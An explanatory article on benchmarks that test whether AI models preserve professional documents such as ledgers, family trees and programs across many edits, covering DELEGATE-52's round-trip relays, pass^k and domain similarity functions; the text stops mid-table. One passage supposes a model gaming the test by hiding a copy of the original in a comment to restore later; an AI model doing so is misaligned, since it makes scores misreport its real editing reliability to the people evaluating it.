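# Benchmarks for the long-horizon reliability of AI in professional documents, from ledgers and code to family trees

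## What does it mean for an AI to preserve a professional document?

Benchmarks for the long-horizon reliability of AI in professional documents test whether an AI model can edit a working file many times without damaging the parts it wasn't asked to change. The files are artefacts, meaning files that a profession works on and relies on, such as an accounting ledger, a computer program or a family-tree file.

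A made-up case shows the kind of failure these tests are designed to detect. The treasurer of a small charity keeps the year's accounts in one text file and asks a model to regroup the entries by type of expense. The model returns a file with the right headings, every entry under the correct one and the dates in order, but it has changed a $48.20 payment for tools to $42.80. The treasurer delegated the job to avoid going through the entries one by one, and has no reason to check that line. When the treasurer asks for another change the next month, the wrong amount carries over into the new version.

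The model in such a case is a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a text. It produces tokens, which are words, fragments of words or short runs of digits, one at a time, each depending on what came before. The instruction, the files and the model's own output all have to fit into its context window, the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once. Unless the model has tools for changing one line in place, as a person would in a word processor, it edits a file by writing out the whole file again. It then has to reproduce every amount that was supposed to stay the same, and a ledger with a hundred entries gives it at least a hundred opportunities to make a mistake.

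A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models. Those relevant to the treasurer simulate delegated work, in which a person hands a multi-step task to an AI and checks little between steps. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, give the example of "vibe coding", where people describe the program they want and let the model write it. They point out that people who delegate may lack the time or expertise to review the changes. Lack of expertise is the harder problem, because the treasurer could at least compare the ledger with the receipts, whereas someone who needs a model's help to edit a crystallography file may be unable to tell a good result from a bad one.

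### Three artefacts

Here is one entry from a plain-text ledger, in the syntax that the accounting programs Ledger and hledger read:

```
2026-03-14 Hardware store
    Expenses:Workshop:Tools      $48.20
    Assets:Checking
```

The date, the payee, the two accounts and the amount all carry meaning. The colons do too, because they place tools under workshop costs and workshop costs under expenses. The amounts in an entry must add up to zero, and if one line has no amount, the software fills in whatever balances the rest, here −$48.20. This is convenient, but it would also hide the treasurer's error, because the software would balance $42.80 with −$42.80. Writing out both amounts exposes such an error only if the model doesn't change both.

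Column alignment is only layout, but some of the spacing matters. Account names may contain single spaces, so at least two spaces have to separate the name from the amount. With only one, the software reads the amount as part of the name.

The instruction determines which parts of a file should stay the same. Laban and colleagues test models on a real ledger from Hack Club, a non-profit. Their instructions include splitting it into separate files by expense category, converting the amounts to euros, and rewriting it in the format of another accounting program, Beancount. Converting to euros should change every amount but no dates, while splitting by category should not change any amounts.

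A short program in the language Python has a different anatomy:

```
def invoice_total(items, tax=0.20):
    net = sum(quantity * price for quantity, price in items)
    return round(net * (1 + tax), 2)
```

This function multiplies quantities by prices, adds them up, adds 20% tax and rounds to two decimal places. If a model turns 0.20 into 0.02, the program still runs, but every invoice is too low. Renaming `net` to `subtotal` in both places has no effect, but renaming `tax` is riskier, because other parts of the program may refer to it by name when they use the function. Blank lines don't matter, but indentation does, because Python uses it to decide which lines belong to the function. In a recipe or a letter, the same spaces would only affect the layout.

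Family-tree programs commonly exchange data in a format called GEDCOM. A much reduced example has two persons and one family:

```
0 @I1@ INDI
1 NAME Anna /Berg/
1 BIRT
2 DATE 4 MAR 1871
1 FAMC @F1@
0 @I2@ INDI
1 NAME Karl /Berg/
1 FAMS @F1@
0 @F1@ FAM
1 HUSB @I2@
1 CHIL @I1@
```

The number at the start of each line gives its level, so the date at level 2 belongs to the birth (BIRT) above it. The codes between @ signs are identifiers. Anna is I1, Karl is I2, and F1 is a family with Karl as husband and Anna as child. Anna's record points to F1 as the family she was born into (FAMC), Karl's record points to it as the family in which he is a spouse (FAMS), and F1 points back to both of them. The file therefore records each link twice, so an edit to one end needs a matching edit at the other.

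The identifiers are arbitrary, so changing F1 to F7 throughout the file leaves the same tree. But changing it only in Anna's record cuts the link from Anna to her father or, if the file already has a family F7, points Anna to someone else's parents. Every name and date would still be correct, so a reader skimming the file for odd names or impossible dates would find none.

In all three formats, the number of characters changed is a poor measure of the damage. Laban and colleagues give the example of a recipe in which 200 g of butter can become 0.2 kg without harm, but not 800 g, even though the change to 0.2 kg alters more characters.

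### Getting it right every time

Whether an edit "worked" involves three separate questions: whether the model did what the user asked, whether it left the rest of the document intact, and whether it does both every time. The treasurer's model did the regrouping but damaged the rest of the ledger. A model that returned the ledger unchanged would have preserved it perfectly without doing the regrouping.

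Consistency needs its own measure because a language model usually chooses its tokens partly at random, so the same instruction can produce a good file on one run and a bad one on the next. The usual measure is pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that *all* k independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged across tasks. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed it for customer service. In that test, a model acts as an agent for a shop or an airline, and after each conversation with a simulated customer, a program compares the company's database with the one correct end state. The older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which suits a programmer who can try several solutions and keep whichever passes the tests.

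To estimate it, they run each task n times and count the successes, c. The estimate for the task is the share of all possible selections of k runs that contain only successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Say a model succeeds in nine runs out of ten. There are 45 ways to pick two runs, and 36 of them avoid the failure, so pass^2 is 80%. Every pair contains at least one success, so pass@2 is 100%. The same ten runs look flawless by one measure and mediocre by the other.

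The effect grows quickly with k. If a model has a 95% chance of succeeding on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it succeeds ten times in a row with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%.

This figure assumes that every task carries the same 5% risk of failure, which is the worst case for a given average. At the other extreme, a model might always succeed on 95 tasks out of 100 and always fail on the other five, in which case its single-try average and its pass^10 would both be 95%. A person delegating work can learn to keep those five tasks away from the model, but can do little about a risk spread evenly over all tasks. Real models fall in between. In the retail half of τ-bench, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, succeeded on about 61% of tasks in one try and on about 25% in all eight tries. If it had had a 61% chance on every task, it would have succeeded in all eight tries on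 only about 2% of them, so it must have been fairly reliable on some tasks.

Current models are far better on a single try, but they are still less reliable across repeated tries and related versions of a question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in 136 families of four closely related versions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer all four versions of a question correctly four times each, the average for those five fell to 85.8%.

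For one of them, Gemini 4 Carbon, most of the loss comes from changing the version of a question rather than repeating it. The model scored 95.6% on a single try and 93.8% when it had to answer the same question correctly four times. If errors were independent and equally likely on every question, the second score would have been about 84%, so the model mostly gets a given question right every time or wrong every time. When it had to answer all four versions correctly, it scored 80.5%, not much above the 77.4% that Kelly and colleagues calculate for unrelated failures. Success on one version is therefore a weak guarantee of success on a very similar one.

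That is probably the more relevant finding for documents, since someone who edits a file ten times rarely gives the same instruction ten times. The percentages don't carry over to document editing, because the questions involve no files to edit, the researchers kept only questions that at least one model got wrong during development, and about three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images. On the text-only families, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97% by the strict measure.

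### Two meanings of "long-horizon"

Researchers use "long-horizon" in two senses, one of which is the length of a single task in human working time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the evaluation group METR defines a model's time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks that METR predicts the model will complete at a given rate, such as half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that models are quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research and development, and that their abilities are getting harder to measure.

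A long horizon can also mean many successive edits to one file, which is the meaning that matters for the treasurer. Each edit may be small. Twenty changes to a ledger might take a bookkeeper an afternoon, and a model with a 50% horizon of that length could be expected to fail about half the time. Such a model is of little use to someone who needs the ledger intact.

Successive edits also differ from the repeated attempts behind pass^k, because each edit starts from the file the previous one left, while each pass^k attempt starts afresh. A wrong amount therefore stays wrong until somebody notices it, and a missing entry may make a later instruction impossible to carry out. If each of ten edits has an independent 95% chance of doing no damage, the file stays undamaged through all ten about 60% of the time, as in the worked case. That figure is only a rough guide for successive edits, and it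 doesn't measure how bad the damage is when it occurs.

Laban and colleagues at Microsoft Research published the benchmark DELEGATE-52 in April 2026 to measure how well AI preserves the professional documents it edits. Most earlier tests of editing dealt with one kind of file, such as code, news articles or charts. Broader tests of professional work needed experts to write or annotate the answers, which is expensive and limits their scope. Tests of long interaction mostly measured whether a system could recall earlier sessions, rather than what state the files were in afterwards. DELEGATE-52 has 310 work environments in 52 domains, including accounting, genealogy and music notation. Each environment contains a real document, editing instructions and some related files that the model doesn't need. The model has to reverse each of its own edits, so the original document serves as the answer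 and experts don't have to write one.

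## How does a round-trip task test a model without an answer key?

DELEGATE-52 has 2,125 edit tasks. An answer key would require a correct file for each one, written by accountants, crystallographers, genealogists and specialists in 49 other fields.

Long sequences of edits make the problem much worse. If a test applies seven edits one after another, the correct file at each stage depends on all the earlier edits, and there are 5,040 possible orders. The experts would have to choose one order in advance or write thousands of answers for a single ledger.

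Reversal avoids the need for a separate answer key, because the original document is the answer to every task. The idea comes from machine translation, where people translate a text into another language and back to see how much of it survives. It still takes specialist knowledge to write pairs of instructions that cancel out, and to build the parser and similarity function that decide whether two files in a given field have the same content. But each field needs only one set of these programs, instead of a separate answer for every task.

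### From one edit to a relay

A round trip starts from a seed document, s. The language model (LLM in the formulas) receives s together with a forward instruction, x→, and produces a transformed document, t:

t = LLM(s; x→)

In a new session, the model receives t with a backward instruction, x←, and produces a reconstruction, ŝ:

ŝ = LLM(t; x←)

The similarity function then gives sim(s, ŝ), a number from 0 to 1. If the backward instruction exactly reverses the forward one, a perfect model restores all the content and sim(s, ŝ) = 1. The calculation never uses a correct version of t, so nobody checks t.

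Laban and colleagues give the model no memory of earlier interactions in the new session because work on a real file may stretch over days and involve several people. This also keeps the model from seeing the seed document, which it could otherwise copy instead of reversing the edit.

A relay is a chain of round trips in which each one starts from the previous reconstruction. If ŝ(i) is the document after i round trips, and ŝ(0) is the seed document, then round trip number i consists of two steps:

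t(i) = LLM(ŝ(i−1); x→(i))

ŝ(i) = LLM(t(i); x←(i))

The reconstruction score after k interactions is

RS@k = sim(s, ŝ(k/2))

Each round trip takes two interactions, so RS@2 is the score after one round trip and RS@20 is the score after ten, the length of the main experiment. There is no RS@3 because after three interactions the file is still transformed and there is nothing to compare it with.

Each score compares the current file with the seed document, not with the file from the previous round trip. Suppose the first two round trips do no damage and the third loses a tenth of the content. RS@6 is then about 0.9. If the fourth round trip is flawless, RS@8 is still about 0.9, because a flawless edit doesn't restore the lost content.

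Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test. Nobody at work splits a ledger and merges it again ten times. Twenty ordinary requests would leave a file in a new state, whereas half of the interactions in a relay undo the other half. In both cases, the model has to preserve the rest of the file through every edit.

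An environment has about seven edit tasks on average, so a relay of ten round trips usually has to repeat some. The relay runs through all the tasks in random order, then reshuffles them and starts again. When Laban and colleagues instead repeated a single edit task ten times, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 averaged 87.1% after 20 interactions, against 66.9% when the tasks alternated, although the first round trip lowered the score by about the same amount in both conditions. RS@20 therefore depends on the mix of tasks as well as the number of interactions, and an environment with five tasks is probably an easier test than one with ten.

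### The Hack Club ledger, there and back

One edit task for the Hack Club ledger has a forward instruction to split `hack_club.ledger` into separate files by expense category, and a backward instruction to merge those files into one in chronological order. The model also sees five distractors, including a chart of accounts and the organisation's expense reimbursement policy.

Four made-up entries are enough to show where such a round trip can lose information:

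```
2026-03-02 Stationery shop
    Expenses:Office         $12.00
    Assets:Checking        -$12.00

2026-03-02 Train tickets
    Expenses:Travel         $64.50
    Assets:Checking        -$64.50

2026-03-05 Donation
    Assets:Checking        $200.00
    Income:Donations      -$200.00

2026-03-09 Student workshop
    Expenses:Travel         $90.00
    Expenses:Office         $15.00
    Assets:Checking       -$105.00
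```

The stationery goes into an office file and the train tickets into a travel file. The donation has no expense category, so a model that follows the instruction literally might leave it out. The second session would not reveal the omission, because it starts from the new files. Declarations at the top of a ledger, such as a list of accounts, have no category either.

The workshop belongs to two categories. If the model copies the whole entry into both files, the merged ledger may contain it twice and overstate spending by $105. If the model divides the entry, each part needs its own line for the checking account. Every total in the merged ledger would still be right, but it would show payments of $90 and $15 where the bank statement shows one of $105.

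Splitting also discards the order of entries within a day. The stationery and the train tickets have the same date, so once they are in different files, the dates can't show which came first.

When merging the files, the model might overlook one or put an entry in the wrong place. If a ledger has two identical bus fares on one day, the model might mistake the second for a duplicate and delete it. It might also repair some earlier damage, for instance by noticing that the workshop appears twice and keeping one copy. The model rewrites every entry in both directions, so the train fare could change from $64.50 to $65.40 at any of 20 steps in a full relay.

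Laban and colleagues' environment has ten edit tasks. Besides the category split, the euro conversion and the Beancount version, they include splitting the ledger by the person reimbursed, converting it to CSV, a plain-text table format, and rearranging it for fund accounting, in which a non-profit keeps separate accounts for money with different purposes. Each task puts different information at risk. In a table, for example, the workshop entry has to become either one wide row or three linked rows that the backward edit has to recognise as a single payment.

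### Making an edit reversible

Some everyday edits lose information even when nobody makes a mistake. In the euro conversion, at a made-up rate of €0.92 to the dollar, a payment of $48.19 becomes €44.3348, which a ledger would normally round to €44.33. Converting that back gives $48.1848, or $48.18, which is a cent short. At this rate, 8% of amounts come back a cent too high or too low. Whoever writes the instruction can prevent this by asking for more decimal places, or for a note of the original amount beside each new one.

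Laban and colleagues use this kind of record-keeping extensively. Their example is an edit that reorders the sections of a document. The new version doesn't show the old order, so they also instruct the model to save the old order in a separate file, `original_order.csv`, for use in the backward edit. For the Hack Club ledger, a similar record could show which of two payments on the same day came first.

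The device would work for family trees too. Before publishing a tree online, a genealogist might want to reduce the birth dates of living people to the year. That edit is irreversible by itself, but it becomes reversible if the model also writes a file with each person's identifier and full date of birth. But the model can make mistakes in this file too. If it swaps two identifiers, the backward edit will give two people each other's birth dates, even if it follows the file exactly.

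Record-keeping lets a round trip cover many more kinds of edits, but it makes the task less realistic, since few people who ask for a document to be reordered also ask for a record of the old order. Round trips still can't cover some edits. A model can't restore material it was told to delete for good, and a request to make a recipe more appealing has many acceptable results and no single inverse.

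Reversibility is one of nine rules that Laban and colleagues set for edit tasks. Another is that an edit may add material only if it also changes what was already in the document. If the task were only to append a table of monthly totals to a ledger, the model could reverse it by deleting the table and would never have to touch the entries.

The instructions must also read like ordinary requests, with no sign that a reversal will follow. Otherwise, a model might save a copy of the original in a comment and restore it later. Where exact file names would reveal too much, the instructions use wildcards, such as `*.ledger` for all ledger files. A request to save the original order in a separate file is still a fairly strong hint.

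Laban and colleagues also require that the tasks in an environment are independent, so that a perfect model scores 1 whatever order they come in. Reversibility alone doesn't guarantee this, because a score of 1 only means that the similarity function found no difference. The function for recipes, for example, ignores the order of the ingredients. If one round trip reordered the ingredients and a later instruction referred to "the first three", the later edit would depend on the earlier one even though the earlier round trip scored 1.

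### Fifty-two kinds of document

To choose the fields, Laban and colleagues listed about 50 areas of professional work and, with the help of AI agents, found more than 100 candidates within them. A field qualified only if it had a standard type of document in readable text, such as .srt files for subtitles or .cif files for crystal structures. They also looked for clear syntax, real examples that anyone could download, and scope for several kinds of edit. The text requirement excludes much of what offices actually produce, since Word and Excel files in their native form are compressed archives. The final 52 fields fall into five categories:

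| Category | Domains | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Code & Configuration | 11 | Python programs, JSON data files |
| Science & Engineering | 11 | crystal structures, molecules |
| Creative & Media | 11 | music notation, screenplays |
| Structured Records | 11 | ledgers, family trees |
| Everyday | 8 | recipes, chess games |

The researchers planned six work environments per domain, or 312 in total, and the finished benchmark has 310. The seed documents are real files of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, mostly from the code-sharing site GitHub, with licences that permit redistribution. The researchers trimmed files that were too long. They avoided teaching examples and famous documents, because a model may have memorised a famous document during training. It could then restore a missing passage from memory, and the reconstruction score would not reflect the loss.

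For each file, the researchers and their AI agents imagined people who might work with it and what they might ask for. For a ledger, these people included an auditor, a grant writer and a board treasurer. A language model then shortened the instructions by removing anything a competent practitioner would already know.

The distractors add another 8,000 to 12,000 tokens, so most of what the model reads in each interaction is irrelevant to the task. Because they are real documents on related subjects, they can make a task unfair. An instruction to merge all CSV files, for instance, would go wrong if a distractor were a CSV file. Laban and colleagues had a language model search for such conflicts, and resolved them by naming the right files in the instruction or removing a distractor. As a last resort, they removed the edit task.

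Laban and colleagues then ran every edit task five times with each of two OpenAI models, GPT 5.2 and GPT 5 Mini. When both models scored below 80%, a language model judged whether the parser, the instructions or the models were at fault. The researchers repaired faulty parsers, rewrote or deleted faulty instructions, and kept tasks that were merely difficult. Final automatic checks confirmed, among other things, that the similarity function gave every seed document a score of exactly 1 when comparing it with itself.

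This procedure should catch tasks that are badly broken, but a pair of instructions with a built-in loss of 5% would pass. In the main results, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model in the experiment, averaged 96.8% after one round trip, so the average built-in loss can hardly be more than about three points. Such losses could add up over ten round trips, though not all of them would. For example, the $48.19 payment lost a cent in the first round trip, but a second loses nothing more, because $48.18 becomes €44.33 and then $48.18 again.

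AI also had a large part in building the benchmark, mainly through two Anthropic models, Claude 4.5 Opus and Claude 4.6 Opus, which a researcher directed. Claude 4.6 Opus is also one of the 19 models in the main experiment, and it is hard to tell whether helping to build the benchmark gave it an advantage. The seed documents are real files from outside, but a model may follow instructions more easily if a closely related model helped write them.

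### Earlier tests that repeat or reverse

Repeated translation is the most familiar way to pass a text through a model many times. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small language models translate English texts of 100 to 200 words into another language and back 100 times. In one news report, the figure of 50,000 stayed the same while nearly everything around it changed. The original said that a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off the lorry and wrote off a £50,000 car. With Thai as the intermediate language, the text said after ten rounds that a bus was fined $50,000, and after 100 rounds that a small car had received $50,000 in compensation.

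To measure this drift, Mohamed and colleagues broke each text into single claims and had another model check them against the original. On news articles, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B lost factual accuracy between four and five times as fast through Thai as through French. German and Dutch also caused relatively little drift, and stricter instructions reduced it. But translation has no exact inverse, because a sentence usually has several good translations and none of them fully determines the original wording. Some of the change would therefore occur even with a perfect translator.

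Computer code allows a stricter standard, because running two programs on the same inputs shows whether they behave alike on those inputs. Min, Ding and colleagues (2024) used this in *Beyond Accuracy*, in a test called IdentityChain. A model writes a program from a description, describes that program in words, and then writes a new program from its own description. *Beyond Accuracy* introduced the Test Output Match score to measure whether the programs give the same outputs. IdentityChain tests whether a model's descriptions and programs agree, so a faulty program can pass if the model describes the fault accurately. Changes to comments or variable names don't affect the score, so the test is unsuitable for a file whose owner wants them left alone.

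*Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (Maveli, Vergari and Cohen, 2026) requires the decoded text to match the original exactly. It tests whether 15 openly available models can work through four compression algorithms without running any code, using 250 short texts that imitate logs, tables and configuration files. The simplest algorithm, run-length encoding, turns AAAB into (A, 3), (B, 1), and decoding has to produce AAAB again. Unlike translation, these algorithms have exact inverses, so any loss comes from the model's errors.

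An ordinary program can also compute the right answer in each direction, so Maveli and colleagues could mark the two halves separately. DELEGATE-52 can't do this because it has no correct version of t. Their marks differed widely between the halves. After extra training on worked examples, the strongest model, QwQ-32B, found the right answer within five attempts for 79% of encodings but only 31% of decodings with arithmetic coding, one of the harder algorithms. A round-trip score alone would not have shown which half went wrong.

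Before that training, QwQ-32B produced exactly the right run-length encoding 32% of the time, although its outputs were on average 80% similar to the right ones, character by character. All 15 models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so these percentages are a poor guide to what current models can do. The gap between 32% and 80% still shows how harsh an exact-match rule would be for documents, since a ledger with one extra blank line would fail completely.

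*ConsistencyChecker* (Hong, Yu and You, 2025) comes closest to the relay. It starts with an English paragraph or a program and applies several pairs of inverse operations to it separately. It then applies every pair again to each result, so the versions form a tree. With three pairs, such as translation into French, German or Spanish and back, the first round gives three texts, the second nine and the third 27. For programs, one operation might replace a multiplication with repeated addition, and its inverse would change it back. The researchers then compare the programs' outputs for 20 test inputs.

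A tree shows which operation caused the damage. In one case, a small version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 reduced a paragraph of about 290 tokens to about 40 during a round trip through French. Later results on that branch stayed poor, while those on the German and Spanish branches remained good. Scores can also recover. Llama 3.1 70B did better on programs after three round trips than after two, possibly because it fixed bugs it had introduced earlier.

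However, trees grow too fast for long sequences. Ten round trips with three pairs would produce 59,049 final texts, whereas a relay produces one, and Hong and colleagues stopped at three round trips. DELEGATE-52 runs longer sequences but doesn't cover every branch. It also uses real working files, whereas *ConsistencyChecker* has a language model write the starting texts.

There is some evidence that this kind of score tracks quality. For two language pairs, six models' scores correlated above 0.8 with established automatic measures from WMT 2024, a yearly comparison of translation systems. The result for Czech and Ukrainian is weaker than it looks, because five models scored between 95.9% and 98.1% and the sixth scored 44.9%. A single outlier that large can produce a high correlation almost by itself. The English and Chinese scores have no such outlier.

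The scores also depend heavily on how Hong and colleagues compare two texts. Their main measure uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that roughly represent a text's meaning. By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored 98.0% after three rounds of translation. It scored 68.0% on BLEU, an older measure that counts the word sequences two texts share. Readers can't tell from either score whether a date or an amount in the text changed.

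## How is faithfulness measured in a ledger, a family tree or a program?

A similarity function for working files has to catch a wrong amount and ignore a new layout. Comparing the raw text does both badly.

The same error can get very different scores depending on the measure. Suppose a model changes one amount from $200 to $800 in a made-up ledger of 40 transactions and 8,000 characters, and changes nothing else. The character similarity is 7,999/8,000, or about 0.9999, because only one character differs. The share of transactions left unchanged is 39/40, or 0.975. If the altered transaction states both of its amounts, the ledger fails the balance check and scores 0, because the model changed only one of them.

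A line-by-line comparison, which scores an edit by the share of lines left unchanged, can rate a harmless edit to a family tree below a harmful one. In the GEDCOM file for Anna and Karl Berg, a harmless renumbering of every identifier changes seven of the eleven lines and scores 36%. Pointing Anna's record to the wrong family, F7, changes only one line and scores 91%.

### Parse first, then compare

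Laban and colleagues compare the content of documents instead of their text. For each of the 52 domains in DELEGATE-52, they built a parser, which turns a file into its structured parts, and a similarity function, which compares those parts with the seed document's. In their recipe example, the parser extracts ingredients, steps and tips. Ingredients and steps each count for 40% of the score, and tips count for 20%. Writing 200 g of butter as 0.2 kg does not lower the score.

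Microsoft's researchers preferred existing parsers, such as python-chess for chess games or icalendar for calendars, to writing their own. Some domains also have a cleaning step before parsing, so that slips like extra spaces, a different style of quotation mark or capital letters in keywords don't count as errors. According to Microsoft, the aim is to count meaningful changes to the artefact and ignore superficial differences in formatting or style.

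The errors a parser can safely ignore depend on the format. Extra spaces are harmless in a recipe, but spacing affects meaning in Python and before the amounts in a ledger. If a cleaning step restored a missing space in a ledger before scoring, a file that the treasurer's software misreads would get full marks.

To compare two ledgers, a function also has to work out which returned entry corresponds to which original. If it requires the same date, payee and amount, it can't match the $800 payment, and it counts one missing entry and one invented entry instead of a single wrong digit. If it accepts the closest entry as a match, it has to use each entry only once. Otherwise, a model could delete one of two identical bus fares, and the function would match both originals to the remaining one.

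The function also has to set the penalty for a wrong amount. Suppose each of the 40 entries has five fields: a date, a payee, two accounts and an amount. If one wrong field makes the whole entry count as wrong, the $800 error lowers the score by 1/40, or 2.5 points. If each field is scored separately, the error lowers it by 1/200, or half a point. Both rules are defensible, but the first penalizes this error five times as heavily.

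For a family tree, the function needs to replace each identifier with what it refers to, so that Anna is "a child of Karl Berg" instead of "a child of F1". It also needs to preserve how precise each date is. GEDCOM allows a date to be "2021", "JAN 2021" or "BET 2020 AND 2021", which means some time between those two years. A function that reduces dates to a single year would treat the first two as equal and so miss the loss of the month. It would also have to replace the third with a year that the genealogist never claimed to know.

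For a program, the obvious starting point is Python's own parser, which breaks the text into functions, statements and expressions. The parser discards comments and blank lines, so a similarity function that relied on it alone would not penalize a model for deleting every comment. It keeps variable names, so unless the function allows for renaming, changing `net` to `subtotal` throughout would lower the score even though the program behaves the same.

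### Removing blocks to calibrate the score

Laban and colleagues test each similarity function by ablation, removing pieces of a document. If they remove K of its N logical blocks, the score must fall to 1 − K/N or lower. A ledger that has lost four of its 40 transactions may therefore score at most 0.9. This rules out functions that would still give a model a score of 0.98 after it dropped a tenth of the entries.

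Weighting the parts makes the rule harder to satisfy. Suppose a recipe has ten ingredients, eight steps and two tips, and the function adds up the three weighted parts. Removing one ingredient lowers the score by a tenth of 40%, or 4 points, but the rule requires a drop of at least 5, because one block in 20 is gone. Removing one tip lowers the score by 10 points. A plain weighted sum can meet the rule for every block only if each part's weight equals its share of the blocks, which here means 50% for ingredients, 40% for steps and 10% for tips. With any other weights, the function needs an extra penalty for missing content, or the test has to remove all kinds of block in proportion.

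A bigger gap is that the rule only covers missing blocks. A scoring function that counted a ledger's entries and ignored the amounts would pass, since removing four of 40 entries would lower its score to exactly 0.9. But it would also give a perfect score to a ledger that listed $800 instead of $200. To test for that, the researchers would have to damage values as well as delete blocks, and decide in advance how much each kind of damage should lower the score.

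### Could a general-purpose measure do the job?

Writing 52 parsers is a lot of work, so Laban and colleagues checked whether several ready-made measures that need no knowledge of the format would give similar results. They used these measures to rescore 9,851 reconstructed documents from their main experiment, taking up to ten from each combination of domain and score band so that good and bad reconstructions were about equally common.

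Two of these compare the text directly. The Levenshtein ratio reflects how many characters differ, and ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order. Others compare the embeddings of whole documents, and BERTScore compares the embeddings of individual tokens. Laban and colleagues also used two OpenAI models, GPT 5.4 and the much smaller GPT 5 Nano, to rate from 0 to 100 how equivalent the two documents were in their field.

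To see how well these scores agreed with those of the domain functions, they used Spearman correlation, written ρ, which compares rankings. Each measure ranks the documents from best to worst, and d is the difference between a document's two ranks. With n documents and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

If two measures rank five documents identically, ρ is 1. If one of them swaps the top two and the bottom two, four documents are each one place out, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Unrelated rankings give about 0. ρ depends only on the order, so a measure that scored every document 20 points too low would still have a perfect correlation.

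GPT 5.4's scores agreed most closely with those of the domain functions, with a correlation of 0.634. ROUGE-L, which costs nothing to run, did almost as well, at 0.624. Part of this agreement came from easy cases, because any measure can detect that a file has lost half its length. Laban and colleagues therefore looked separately at about 4,600 hard cases, in which the reconstruction was between 80% and 120% as long as the seed document. On these, the correlation fell to 0.474 for GPT 5.4 and to about 0.40 for the surface measures. BERTScore had the lowest correlation, 0.284, but it can process only 512 tokens at a time and so covered just the opening of most documents.

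A correlation of 0.474 means that GPT 5.4's ranking accounts for about 22% of the variation in the other ranking (0.474² ≈ 0.22). Some of the drop from 0.634 is probably a statistical effect. Leaving out files that have shrunk or swollen removes many of the worst reconstructions, and correlations tend to fall when the remaining cases are more alike, even if the judge assesses them just as well.

Text overlap also gave scores that were too low, because a model can rearrange or reformat a file without changing its content. Embeddings and model judges gave scores that were too high to documents that looked right but contained serious errors. The $800 ledger is the sort of document they would overrate, since its subject and structure are unchanged and 39 of its transactions are correct.

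This comparison cannot show that the domain scores are right, because it uses them as the standard. If GPT 5.4 lowered a program's score for a deleted comment that the parser ignored, its correlation with the domain scores would fall even though its grade was more accurate. Laban and colleagues nevertheless cite the comparison as further validation of their functions. It does show that the general-purpose measures disagree with the domain functions, and the known weaknesses of text overlap make it plausible that the domain functions are usually the better guide. To settle which is more accurate, people who know each format would have to grade a sample of files without seeing any of the scores.

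The evidence that low scores are accurate is stronger than the evidence for high ones. When Laban and colleagues inspected low-scoring reconstructions, they consistently found real loss or corruption. While debugging the parsers, they also checked whether a function had wrongly rejected any of the files with very low scores. A high score for a damaged file is harder to find because nothing flags the file for inspection. Their main protection against such scores is the ablation test, which can miss wrong values. They acknowledge that damage a parser fails to capture goes undetected, and they expect this to cause a small bias.

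### Other ways to compare two structured files

The simplest alternative is to convert both files to a canonical form, a standard layout that removes harmless variation, and check whether the results are identical. For a ledger, a program could sort the entries by date, fill in missing amounts and standardise the spacing. But the standard is hard to choose. Sorting by date and payee, for example, erases the original order of payments within a day, which a treasurer may need to reconcile the ledger with a bank statement.

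A canonical family tree needs standard identifiers, for instance numbers assigned in order of name and date of birth. This scheme can't order two men called Karl Berg whose dates of birth are unknown. If the model drops one person near the front of the list, everyone after that person gets a new number, so a single deletion looks like damage to nearly the whole file.

Tree edit distance avoids this all-or-nothing comparison. Many formats nest one thing inside another, as a GEDCOM file nests a date inside a birth, and such a file can be drawn as a tree whose nodes are its elements. The distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one tree into the other. *FOLBench* (2026) uses it to compare logical formulas, and *LIFT* (2026) to compare tables. They convert the distance into a similarity differently, where |A| and |B| are the numbers of nodes in the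 two trees:

*FOLBench*: 1 − distance / max(|A|, |B|)

*LIFT*: 1 − distance / (|A| + |B|)

If two trees have the same shape and 100 nodes each, but every label in one is wrong, the distance between them is 100. The similarity is then 0 by *FOLBench*'s formula and 0.5 by *LIFT*'s. A reader who saw only "50% similar" would be unlikely to guess that every label was wrong.

In its basic form, the method also counts any replaced label as one edit, whether the model changed $200 to $800 or rewrote a long note. *LIFT* also tries a version that counts edits by character, but long strings can dominate the result. A rewritten note of 300 characters might count as 300 edits, while the wrong amount still counts as one.

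The standard method takes the order of neighbouring elements into account, which suits the steps of a recipe but not its ingredients. *TaxoBench* (2026), which compares classifications of research papers, uses a variant that ignores the order of categories under the same heading. A function for comparing recipes would need both versions.

Tree edit distance doesn't help with the Bergs, because in a tree built from GEDCOM's level numbers, an identifier is just a label. Renumbering the file still counts as seven edits, and giving Anna the wrong parents counts as one. The comparison has to treat each file as a graph, with links running directly from person to person, and match the people in one graph to those in the other. *Object Aligner* (2026), a scoring method for nested data, does this for records that refer to one another, so that renumbering doesn't count as a change. Linguists face the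 same task when they compare graphs of sentence meaning, where the names of the nodes are also arbitrary.

No fast method is known that always finds the best match between two graphs. A common approximation gives every possible pair of items a cost and then looks for the cheapest complete set of pairs. Even this has a trap. Suppose two original entries, P and Q, have to pair up with two returned entries, p and q, and the similarities are as follows:

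| | p | q |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Q | 0.8 | 0.1 |

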